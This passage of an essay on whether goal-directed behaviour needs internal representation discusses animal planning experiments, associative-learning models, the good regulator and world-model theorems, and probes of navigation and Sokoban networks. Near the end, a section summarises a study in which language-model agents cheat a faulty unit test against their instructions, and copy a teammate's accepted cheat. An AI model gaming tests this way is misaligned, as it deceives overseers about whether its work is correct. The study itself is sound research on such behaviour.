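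A feedback theorist could accept everything up to step 4 and question the last step. Seeing the grooming changed the macaque, but a lasting change isn't necessarily a stand-in. Success feedback doesn't explain the change, though, because a macaque that has only watched the grooming has not itself succeeded or failed. Facchin suggests that simple association might be enough. Closely affiliated monkeys are often near each other, and dominant ones often show their rank in ways that even untrained people can see. A macaque could therefore come to associate the groomer with its powerful ally. That association might explain the behaviour without representation, but the macaque would not have learned it from success.

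### Information in the surroundings

Facchin's own objection is to step 4. On Facchin's reading, Clark and Toribio must assume that when a target doesn't supply the information an agent needs, the surroundings generally don't supply it either. Without this assumption, representation-hungry problems would be much like the ones the robots solve, and there would be no special reason to posit representations for them.

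To show that the assumption is false, Facchin describes Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She can't see it from the airport and has never had a chance to learn the way. She follows the signs to the train, changes to the yellow metro line at the central station, counts three stops, climbs the stairs and finds the cathedral. Facchin gives many other examples. Expert bartenders line up the glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps leave a chemical mark where they have searched, so they don't need to remember those places. Some robots without memory have solved mazes because their position relative to the walls preserved the information they needed for the next turn.

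These examples show that surroundings often contain more information than we expect. But the signs in Milan only show Benedetta how to reach the cathedral; they don't make it her destination. A commuter next to her can read the same signs and get off at a different stop. Something about Benedetta makes her follow some signs and ignore others, and a representation of her goal is supposed to explain this. Facchin replies that this asks for a positive theory of how her mind works, which someone who only wants to defuse the challenge needn't give. Facchin also mentions a robot cricket that picks out the male's song because its body makes it deaf to everything else. That is a good explanation for a creature with one fixed interest, but Benedetta's goal may change a minute later, and she will then follow different signs.

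The argument also sets out to refute a claim that Clark and Toribio don't need, that surroundings are generally short of information. They wanted to block an inference from a few robots to the conclusion that no cognition involves representation, and a few cases where the information is missing are enough to do that. Facchin admits that dreaming strongly resists treatment without representation but sets it aside as exceptional, even though an exception is enough to challenge a claim about all cognition.

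Facchin makes a stronger case about abstract targets. In the 1980s Gorman and Sejnowski trained a network to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, although no single feature of the echo distinguishes them. One version had no layer between its inputs and its outputs and still did well. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in its middle layers, so Facchin concludes that this version had none. If that is right, an agent can respond to some abstract targets without anything inside it standing in for them. But the case is less like the pope's belongings than it seems, because some combination of features does separate the two kinds of echo, while no combination of colours and shapes makes a ring the pope's.

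Facchin's second argument grants step 4. Representationalists usually say that even ordinary seeing has abstract targets. A ball casts the same image on the retina as a ball twice as big and twice as far away, so the image alone doesn't determine the ball's size or distance. They also say that signals from a moving arm reach the brain too late to control the movement, which makes the arm absent in Clark and Toribio's sense. If so, every robot that steers by its sensors solves representation-hungry problems. Since Clark and Toribio agree that these robots don't represent anything, Facchin concludes that by their own standards someone has already met the challenge.

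A representationalist can answer that the robots solved easier problems than people do. A slow robot that turns away from walls doesn't have to work out how large anything is, and it can wait for its signals. So its success doesn't show that the same explanation works for human vision or reaching. The argument does show that "absent or abstract" covers too much. If even your own arm counts as absent because its signals arrive a fraction of a second late, we can infer little from absence alone about whether a task needs representation.

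### Plans

In 2014 Degenaar and Myin offered a more direct reply, which Schlosser summarises in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*. They proposed that we imagine something absent by re-enacting earlier perceptions of it, perhaps in new combinations, and that perception itself involves no representation. Schlosser finds this puzzling, since perceiving something directly seems to require its presence. But in the main argument, Schlosser grants for the sake of discussion that we can think about absent and abstract things without representation, and argues that planning would still require it.

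Suppose you decide in January to go on holiday in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. Thinking about the holiday is something you do in January. Carrying out the plan takes months, and during that time you choose a place, book a flight and eventually get up early to catch it. Something has to connect January's decision with all of this. It also has to let you fill in the details later and arrange them as means to the same end. An intention that represents the holiday would do both, and Schlosser argues that nothing else on offer does:

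- Affordances are opportunities for action that one perceives directly, as a chair invites sitting. They might explain how you find your way through the airport, but not why you are there.
- Re-enactment might explain how you deliberated. But you don't have to go through your reasons again every time you take a step towards the holiday.
- Habits explain what people do repeatedly. You might never have taken a holiday like this one, and hardly anyone has a habit of taking master's degrees.

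Schlosser takes more seriously the possibility that deciding is just acquiring a disposition. If you decide to invite a friend to dinner when you next see her, perhaps your decision only means that seeing her will now make you ask. This could work for simple plans that specify both the occasion and the act, but the January decision specifies neither. You can't yet be disposed to board a particular plane, because you don't know where you are going.

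Schlosser argues here from the lack of a good alternative, and doesn't present the argument as a proof. It also depends more on the earlier argument than it seems to, since the state that connects January with April is useful mainly because it concerns a holiday that hasn't happened. But it clarifies a difficulty for the feedback account. You have never tried this plan, so you have had no success with it. At most you have a good record of sticking to your decisions in general, and that record is the same whether you decided on a beach or a master's degree. To explain why you look up flights rather than universities, we need to mention what you decided.

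### Babies before language

Radical enactivists can accept much of this for adults, since people who can plan for April have calendars and a language, the sort of public symbols that Hutto and Myin think content requires. Salay (2019), in *Learning How to Represent*, defends a similar position, that people learn to represent by associating things and becoming skilled users of language. Salay allows that some future-directed behaviour, such as a scrub jay hiding food, might involve no symbols.

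If this is right, children shouldn't represent absent things before they begin to master language, which Rolla, in *Do babies represent?*, puts at around the third year. Some well-known experiments suggest that they do so much earlier. In 1991 Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos showed babies of three and a half months a toy carrot, sometimes tall and sometimes short, that slid along a track behind a screen and came out on the other side. Once the babies were used to this, the experimenters cut a window in the upper half of the screen. The short carrot would pass below the window, but the tall one should have appeared in it. The experimenters used a trick to keep the tall carrot from appearing. The babies looked longer at this impossible event than at the short carrot passing, while babies of three months showed no significant difference.

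In one similar experiment, babies saw a toy standing on a track before a screen came down in front of it. A car then rolled behind the screen and out the other side, as if the toy weren't there. At three and a half months, only the girls looked longer at this, and the effect became reliable after four months of age.

Rolla, who defends radical enactivism, doesn't dispute the looking times, but objects first that the usual inference from them is circular. Researchers infer from a baby's surprise at a strange event that it represents how things ought to go, and then conclude that it represents ordinary events too. The second step assumes that the same process is at work in both cases, which is part of what they wanted to show. This criticism of the second step is fair, but it isn't enough to defend Rolla's view because, as Rolla recognises, a baby that represented only strange events would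 still be representing something long before it could talk.

So Rolla also denies that surprise shows representation. Humans evolved in surroundings where solid things don't vanish, and babies inherit bodies and brains suited to them. Babies also form habits of looking, which bring anticipations. Someone listening to a familiar tune is surprised by a wrong note without having thought about which note should come next. In the same way, Rolla argues, a strange event frustrates the baby's anticipation and the baby keeps looking.

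The comparison with the tune is good, but the carrots are a harder case than it suggests. The window stays empty in both events, so the babies couldn't tell them apart by what appeared in it. They had also seen both carrots many times, so the tall one wasn't new to them. The events differed in whether the hidden carrot was tall enough to show in the window. If the babies looked longer because of this, something in them kept track of the carrot's height after it disappeared. Rolla can call this an anticipation without content, but it does much of what a stand-in is supposed to do.

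The experiments are less of a problem for the feedback account as a theory of goals, because a baby who looks longer isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything. Months later, babies still mistakenly reach for a toy where it used to be hidden, and Rolla notes that a change as slight as putting weights on their wrists can affect whether they make this error. To find out whether keeping track of absent things gives a creature goals, we need to see how the creature uses the information.

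### Tools for later

Animals that make plans would be a good test, since they have neither language nor calendars. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported an experiment with bonobos and orangutans. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they trained five of each species to get fruit from a machine with a tool. They then blocked the machine, let each ape handle suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. Any tools it left behind were gone when it came back, so to get the fruit it had to take a suitable tool with it and bring it back.

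The apes managed this about 30 per cent of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, but individuals differed greatly. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. After a 14-hour overnight wait, she brought the right tool back in 7 of 11 attempts, and a bonobo called Kuno did so in 8 of 12. In a third experiment, four apes needed a hook to get juice, and they did better than chance even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose their tool.

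To test whether the apes just liked holding a tool that had been followed by food, Mulcahy and Call gave other apes the same choice but took the apparatus away. An ape that came back with the right tool got a treat without having to use it. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of these apes never brought the tool and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the main experiments had saved the tool because they would need it. But the control is weaker than it looks, because an ape that never brings the tool back has no chance to learn that doing so earns a treat.

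Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five ravens, four on each of two tasks. In one task, a stone opened a box containing food. In the other, the bird could give a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. Ravens don't normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success would be hard to attribute to a specialised instinct. The birds first learned what the stone and the cap were for, and could find out that some other objects were useless. They then saw the baited box when they had no stone, or met the person when they had no cap. An hour later and in another place, they had to choose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. After a delay, the box or the person came back.

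In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat immediately. The table shows how often the ravens chose the useful object, calculated from each bird's counts.

| Delay | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

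A bird choosing at random would have picked the right object 25 per cent of the time when food was not among the options and 20 per cent when it was. To succeed, the bird also had to keep the object. In the first experiment, the ravens later used the stone in about 11 of 14 trials and exchanged 78 per cent of the caps they had taken. After 17 hours, they used the stone in 89 per cent of trials and exchanged the cap in 96 per cent.

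Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons for thinking that the birds were planning. First, the birds chose the useful object in all eight first trials across both tasks, and went on to use it in six, so they can't have picked up the habit of choosing it during the tests. Second, if the object had a fixed value for them, they should have chosen it over the food equally often with and without a delay, but they chose it more often when they could use it straight away.

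### A model that doesn't look ahead

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that never considers the future. The model stores two sorts of number. One, *v*, is the estimated value of doing something in response to a stimulus, such as taking the cap on seeing it. The other, *w*, is the learned value of the stimulus itself. When an action leads from one stimulus to the next, both numbers change:

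change in *v* = α(*u′* + *w′* − *v*)

change in *w* = α(*u′* + *w′* − *w*)

Here *u′* is the inborn value of the next stimulus, *w′* is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Food has inborn value, while a bottle cap can only acquire learned value by leading to things that have value. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and it is how a dog learns to work for the sound of a clicker.

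In training, the raven takes the cap, meets the person, hands over the cap and gets food. Lind set the food's value at 6 and the learning rate at 0.2. After the first exchange the person is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and after the second the cap is worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Value spreads backwards, as it did for the Q-learner's detour. After 35 exchanges, the number the real ravens had in training, the cap is worth almost 6.

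These settings allow a rough prediction for the first test, ignoring the small penalty that Lind gives each action. The value of taking the cap starts at 1 and rises to nearly 6 after 35 exchanges. The value of taking a useless object also starts at 1 but falls to 0.33 after five fruitless tries. In the model, the chance of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. That gives about 395 for the cap and 4 for the three useless objects together, so a bird that takes one of the four will choose the cap 99 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 85 per cent for the stone, which the birds had used only about eight times.

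So good first choices don't show that a bird is planning, because training can give the object its value before the tests start. The simulated animals also choose the cap over the small piece of food, whose value Lind set at 2. The model reproduces the effect of the delay too. With a delay, the bird has to pick up the object twice for each reward, once from the tray and again later, and only the second time leads to food. Without a delay, every choice can lead straight to food. When Lind removed the learned values of stimuli and left only the link between stimulus and response, the simulated animals never learned to choose the tool or the cap, because food doesn't come directly after taking either one.

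Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real studies, apparently because the ravens had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. But the simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, and the simulated apes brought back the tool in the control test more often than the real rate of 2 in 16. Lind points out that a larger penalty for useless actions would narrow this second gap.

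The simulation depends on several assumptions:

- The animals already knew how to hold things, move between rooms and deal with the experimenters.
- They started with no preference between the useful objects and the others.
- The large reward was worth three times as much as the small one. Kabadayi and Osvath hadn't measured how much the ravens preferred it.
- The ravens had tried the useless objects five times, since the original report didn't give an exact number.
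- What they had learned didn't fade during the delay. This is reasonable, since animals remember for a long time what has brought them food.

A more serious limitation is that Lind compared the model only with the animals' choices. The model can take a tool and use it, but it has no separate action for carrying the tool to a waiting room and bringing it back. Many apes failed to do this, though Dokana rarely failed.

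If Lind is right, the ape and raven results don't support the argument from representation hunger. The future food is absent, but the stone is there on the tray, and past rewards have already made it attractive. This fits the feedback account well, and Facchin could use it as another case in which something present guides behaviour towards something absent. One could still call the stone's learned value a representation of expected reward, but it would not represent the box, the person or tomorrow morning.

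In both studies the animals still got rewards during the tests, so they could keep learning. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in the devaluation experiments. Suppose a raven learns that the stone gets it meat and the cap gets it cheese. With neither object present, the experimenters then make it stop wanting meat, and afterwards offer it the tray. In Lind's model, the stone keeps its value, so the bird should choose it as often as the cap. A bird that knows which object leads to which food should choose the cap.

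Rats pass a test much like this with levers, so a raven that passed it would refute Lind's model but wouldn't show that it was thinking about the next day. A stricter test would vary what happens the next morning. With no stones or caps around, the ravens could learn that a blue light in the evening means the box will be there in the morning, and that a red light means the person will come. On the first evening with both the light and the tray, Lind's model would predict no preference for either object. A raven that took the stone under the blue light and the cap under the red one would be using what it knew about the next morning.

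Lind's model also leaves out scrub jays, perhaps the birds with the best evidence of planning. Kabadayi and Osvath cite experiments in which jays stored a food in the place where it would be missing at breakfast, and in which jays that had eaten their fill of a food still stored it for when they would want it again. Critics suspect that a specialised hoarding instinct explains this behaviour. The model can't yet settle the dispute because it doesn't include hunger, so it can't separate wanting a food now from wanting it later.

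## Whether machines trained on reward build internal models

Researchers can test machines more directly than ravens, because they can train a network on reward alone and then read or change any number inside it. If such networks contain models of their surroundings, learning from success can produce representations, or something very like them, in systems that started with none. Theorists have also tried to prove that any sufficiently capable system must contain a model, whatever its history.

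### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. For example, a regulator might turn a heater on or off depending on whether the weather is cold or mild, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, so it is zero if the room always ends up at the same temperature.

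Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Suppose that in cold weather a regulator sometimes turns the heater on, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes leaves it off, which gives 12. It could make the temperature more predictable by favouring whichever temperature is already more common. So an optimal regulator never gives two responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them and be simpler without doing any worse. This leaves a rule such as "on when cold, off when mild".

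Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system and concluded that the brain, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. But in reinforcement learning a rule like this is just a policy, and it contains nothing about how much the heater warms the room or what the weather will do next. Even leaving the heater on all year would count as a model if it kept the temperature constant. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that making a model usually means reconstructing a system from information about it, and that the theorem doesn't show that regulators do this. The "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also too strong, since they admitted that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

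Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. David Scholten's example, mentioned in the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, is a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which would count as a good regulator. Richard Kennaway argues in the same discussion that the theorem doesn't apply to real thermostats, because they sense the room's temperature and not the weather. Conant and Ashby thought it did, since information about the weather reaches the thermostat through the room. But they considered this an inferior kind of regulation, because the room has to get cold before the thermostat responds. A cow does better in icy wind, because its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled.

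People still take the theorem's title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that having a model isn't enough for consciousness, but it accepts that regulation requires one and says a thermostat has a model of room temperature.

A repaired version of the good regulator theorem holds for every good regulator, but its models depend partly on an observer's interpretation. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts with an observer who decides which combined states of an agent and its environment count as good. If the pair can stay within those states indefinitely, the observer can treat each of the agent's internal states as a belief about what state the environment might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently as the agent receives new input. The belief might be as uninformative as "the environment is in some state or other",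 which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. Their view resembles Egan's claim that content is a gloss, though they add that the patterns that make the observer's interpretation possible are real.

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator does need a model: it must make the best possible decisions, it receives some information early, it has reason to store as little as possible, and what it learns later can change which facts matter. Suppose you look around a kitchen, knowing that someone will later send you back in the dark to fetch something. If you know it will be the kettle, you only need to remember where the kettle is, but if it could be anything, you need to remember where everything is.

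### Agents with many goals

The idea that a variety of possible tasks forces an agent to have a model is also behind a more recent theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, one can recover a model of its environment from its policy. By a world model they mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They make these assumptions:

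- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change.
- The agent observes the whole state, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing given the same goal and the same history.
- The agent can be given goals that consist of several sub-goals in order, and goals of the form "do this or that". The largest number of sub-goals in a sequence is the goal's depth.
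- For all goals up to some depth, the agent succeeds at least a certain fraction as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or design. It works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an artificial version of the mouse on the icy floor tries to go right and succeeds with probability 0.75. We can discover this number without examining the ice. We tell the mouse to try going right from the middle square ten times, coming back after each attempt, and let it choose between two goals, reaching the right-hand square more than seven times or at most seven times. We set up the task so that its actions show which goal it has chosen. The first has a 53% chance of success and the second 47%, so an optimal mouse chooses the first. If we change "seven" to "eight" in both goals, the chances become 24% and 76%, and it switches to the second.

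The switch tells us that the probability of going right is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow the range, and doing the same for every state, action and result gives us the whole model. If the mouse is less than optimal, it might switch too early or too late, so we learn less. Richens and colleagues show that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

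where P is the true probability, n is the maximum depth, and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Suppose the agent succeeds at least half as often as it could, so δ is 0.5, and P is also 0.5. The error is then at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.01 if it can handle depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must contain quite accurate information about its environment. It may know little about rare events, though. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 could be 0.02, which is twice the probability itself.

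Short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action, are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If a short-sighted mouse chooses to go right, we learn that going right is at least as likely as going left to reach the right-hand square, but the chances could be 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything useful about the size of any one of these probabilities, even from the best possible policy of this kind.

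The theorem also doesn't apply to systems with only one goal, however far ahead they look. The Q-learner that takes a detour for a later reward and the matchbox machine have both learned what to do in each state, but nobody can give them a different goal. So the result challenges the idea that an agent could become as flexible as a person without a world model, but not the claim that simple reward learners can manage without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested something like the first idea in 1991, when he said that the world is its own best model.

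Even for flexible agents, the theorem proves only that the policy contains enough information to recover a model. An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and every history. We could work out all the probabilities from this table by the method we used with the mouse, but nothing in it would need to stand for them, just as a tree's rings need not stand for its age. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. A defender of the representational account could reply that no real system could store such a table, so a real agent must work out its answers from something more compact. This is plausible, but it's a practical argument, and we would have to look inside the agent to find out what that is.

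Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything or that act partly at random, and shows that a choice between just two sequences of sub-goals is enough for the proof.

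### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network is model-free, which here means that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its memory has three layers, which it updates three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million moves.

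Other researchers had noticed that networks of this type solve more puzzles if they get extra time before moving. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might have the same effect. To find out, Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan might include, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

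They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's activity. Each probe received the 32 numbers in one layer that corresponded to a single square and predicted what would happen there later in the game. It did much better than a similar probe that received the board itself. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might compute the solution from the board without using the network's activity.

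The probes also showed how the plans developed. The network seemed to extend several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, it replaced an obvious route for a box with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the network's plan matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

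But a probe shows only that an investigator can find the information in the network. The network might compute something that correlates with its future moves and never use it. Showing that the network uses the information requires changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short solution and a long one, including 200 where the player had two routes and 200 where a box did. The network normally chose the short solution. They added the pattern of activity that the probe associated with "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

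| Layer changed | Player takes long route | With random patterns | Box takes long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns had a considerable effect on average, though the effect varied greatly from one set to another, so a high success rate alone would have meant little. The comparison with random patterns makes the results good evidence that the network's moves depend on what the probe identifies as its plan. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route.

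Bush and colleagues require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. This is harder to show in the network, and their evidence consists mainly of examples, such as the blocked route. They also found a plan for only one puzzle at a time, whereas Richens and colleagues have in mind a general model of what every action does in every state. Still, the plan does better on Ramsey's test than the firing pin does. It covers squares the player hasn't reached yet, the network revises it before moving, and changing it changes what the player does many moves later.

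A "model-free" network's ability to do this is less paradoxical than it sounds. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that researchers struggle even to define the difference between model-free and model-based agents precisely. In practice, the label often describes what the designers put in, so we can't infer from it what training produces.

### Maps without sight

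Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) had earlier found signs of maps in networks that nobody had designed to make them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, they trained the networks to find their way around virtual copies of real houses. At the start of each episode, the agent received the coordinates of a target. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It could sense only changes in its position and heading, and had no vision or collision sensor. Its reward depended on getting closer to the target and reaching it.

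The agent reached the target 95% of the time in houses it had never been in. Its routes scored 63% for efficiency, where the shortest possible route scores 100%. A standard wall-following method scored only 46%, even when it was told which way to turn at each wall. The agent depended on its memory. It almost always failed when it could remember only the latest step, and it kept improving as its memory grew to about a thousand steps.

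To find out what this memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from an agent that had found its way from the start to the target into a second blind agent at the start. The second agent's routes scored 85%, because it skipped the first agent's detours and took shortcuts. The memory was equally useful for going from the target back to the start, so it wasn't just a list of moves. A memory from an untrained network that had followed the same path was no better than an empty one.

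They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the memory of an untrained network. If the agent had followed one wall, the plan often included a parallel wall on the other side, as in a corridor. The agent had never touched that second wall, so the network drawing the plan must also have learned what houses are usually like.

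The transplant is better evidence than the floor plans because the memory helped an agent navigate. However, the second agent had been trained to use memories like this, so its success shows that the information was usable, but not exactly how the first agent used it. A follow-up on other navigating networks, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), points out that neural activity might vary with behaviour without controlling it, even when the correlation is about 0.9. It therefore reports interventions on the activity most closely connected with direction and obstacles, and these made navigation worse.

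Researchers have since found rougher maps in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that used the activity of a model moving through a grid to identify what was in each cell, and were right about 70% of the time. Simpler, linear probes were right 39% of the time on one grid, compared with 76% for the more powerful ones. The maps became less accurate after the model had reasoned about what to do. Perhaps the model no longer needed some of the details by then, but probing can't establish this.

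Training on reward doesn't always produce an internal map. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest routes and succeeded every time there, but never in a new house. They also found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents that could see. They suspect that sighted agents don't learn to build a map because they can get the reward in easier ways.

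### What feedback explains and what the model explains

A feedback theorist can attribute much of these results to reward. The blind agents learned to build maps and the Sokoban player learned to plan, without being told to, because doing so brought more reward. The single house shows that a map is less likely to develop when an agent can succeed without one. Reward also affected what went into the maps, as the blind agents tended to forget detours that were irrelevant to reaching the target. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that goals generally determine which differences an agent needs to represent. Someone crossing a road needs to notice the traffic signal, while someone looking for a taxi needs to notice which cars are taxis and whether they are free. Similarly, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) emphasises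 that a world model doesn't have to copy every aspect of the world.

But the history of reward doesn't explain why an agent turns left at a particular corner in a house it has never been in before. Another agent with the same training might turn right there because it has found out different things about the house. To explain the difference, we have to mention what is in their memories. The Sokoban interventions are an even clearer case, since they changed what the network did without changing its training. So feedback explains why the system has a model, and the model helps to explain what it does in new situations.

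This division of labour suits most feedback theorists, but not those who say the system has no representations at all. Those theorists could follow Hutto and Myin and say that the blind agent's memory corresponds to the house without being true or false of it.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over long periods, with rewards based on what happens in the environment rather than on people's opinions of a proposed action. As a claim about where abilities come from, this has much in common with the feedback account. But Silver and Sutton still include representations, suggesting that agents could plan with world models that predict the effects of their actions. They are mainly contrasting experience with imitation,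 and an agent that learns from experience can have as many representations as one that learns from text.

Their proposal depends on being able to express goals as rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that this works only if the preferences behind the goal meet five conditions. One is that for any two outcomes, the agent must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. People may not always meet this condition. For example, someone might be unable to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. If so, a single stream of reward can't fully capture some goals, even if it can teach a machine a great deal about the world.

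### Cheating that spreads without new rewards

In the examples so far, the machine in a new situation still behaved in ways that had brought reward in training. Language models can also change their behaviour after reading about someone else's, with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

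Each agent had to write a program to solve a problem and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code that treated test inputs as special cases. If an agent couldn't complete the task, it was supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its program give the wrong answer that the test expected.

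Only 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the difference between these two conditions did not come from further training on reward.

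The label "success" records how well an activity went, but the activity was a teammate's, and the feedback account is about the results of one's own. One could extend the account to include learning from other people's successes, as when someone copies a colleague who has just had a pay rise. Vaid's other results fit this extension only partly. In one experiment, the record presented the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, but only 72 of 84 did so when it was presented as their own. If past success were what mattered, one would expect the agents' own successes to influence them at least as much.

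Rejecting the cheat also reduced copying less than this account predicts, since an animal that learned only by the law of effect would have no reason to copy something that had just failed. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still used it.

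Vaid offers two explanations, and both could be right. Agents might take the label as permission, or they might simply learn from the record a method that works on the faulty test. Learning the method explains why a rejected cheat still spreads, since the code passes the test regardless of its label. Permission explains why the label makes a difference and why many agents cheated without seeing a cheat. When agents working alone were told in one extra sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

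The effect could last beyond the original problem. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). So whatever the agents had picked up was mostly in the conversation, not in the weights.

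Earlier training still matters, because it affects what a model does with the information. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. If so, training helps explain why one model cheats and another doesn't, although the record is what explains why two copies of the same model behave differently.

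A defender of the representational account would say that the agents cheated because they took the record to mean that cheating was allowed. Some evidence for this comes from a probe that Vaid trained on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 stands for working alone and 1 for being told outright that cheating is permitted, the model scored 0.49 when shown an accepted cheat and 0.35 when shown the same cheat without labels. But the probe doesn't show whether this information influences the model's cheating. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the information, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player's plans, and see whether the cheating stops.

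## Which goal a system has learned

The agents that copied a teammate's cheat might have been trying to pass the faulty test, get their work accepted or follow what looked like normal practice, and copying it served all three aims. Scheffler's example of a cat that could be waiting for a mouse or a bird raised this problem about behaviour at one moment. A history of success doesn't remove the problem, because the things that brought success usually occurred together.

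The standard example in philosophy is the frog that snaps at pellets as well as flies. The frog could be aiming at flies, at food or at small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, a catch that fit one of these descriptions nearly always fit all three. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed if its goal is food but succeeded if its goal is small dark moving things.

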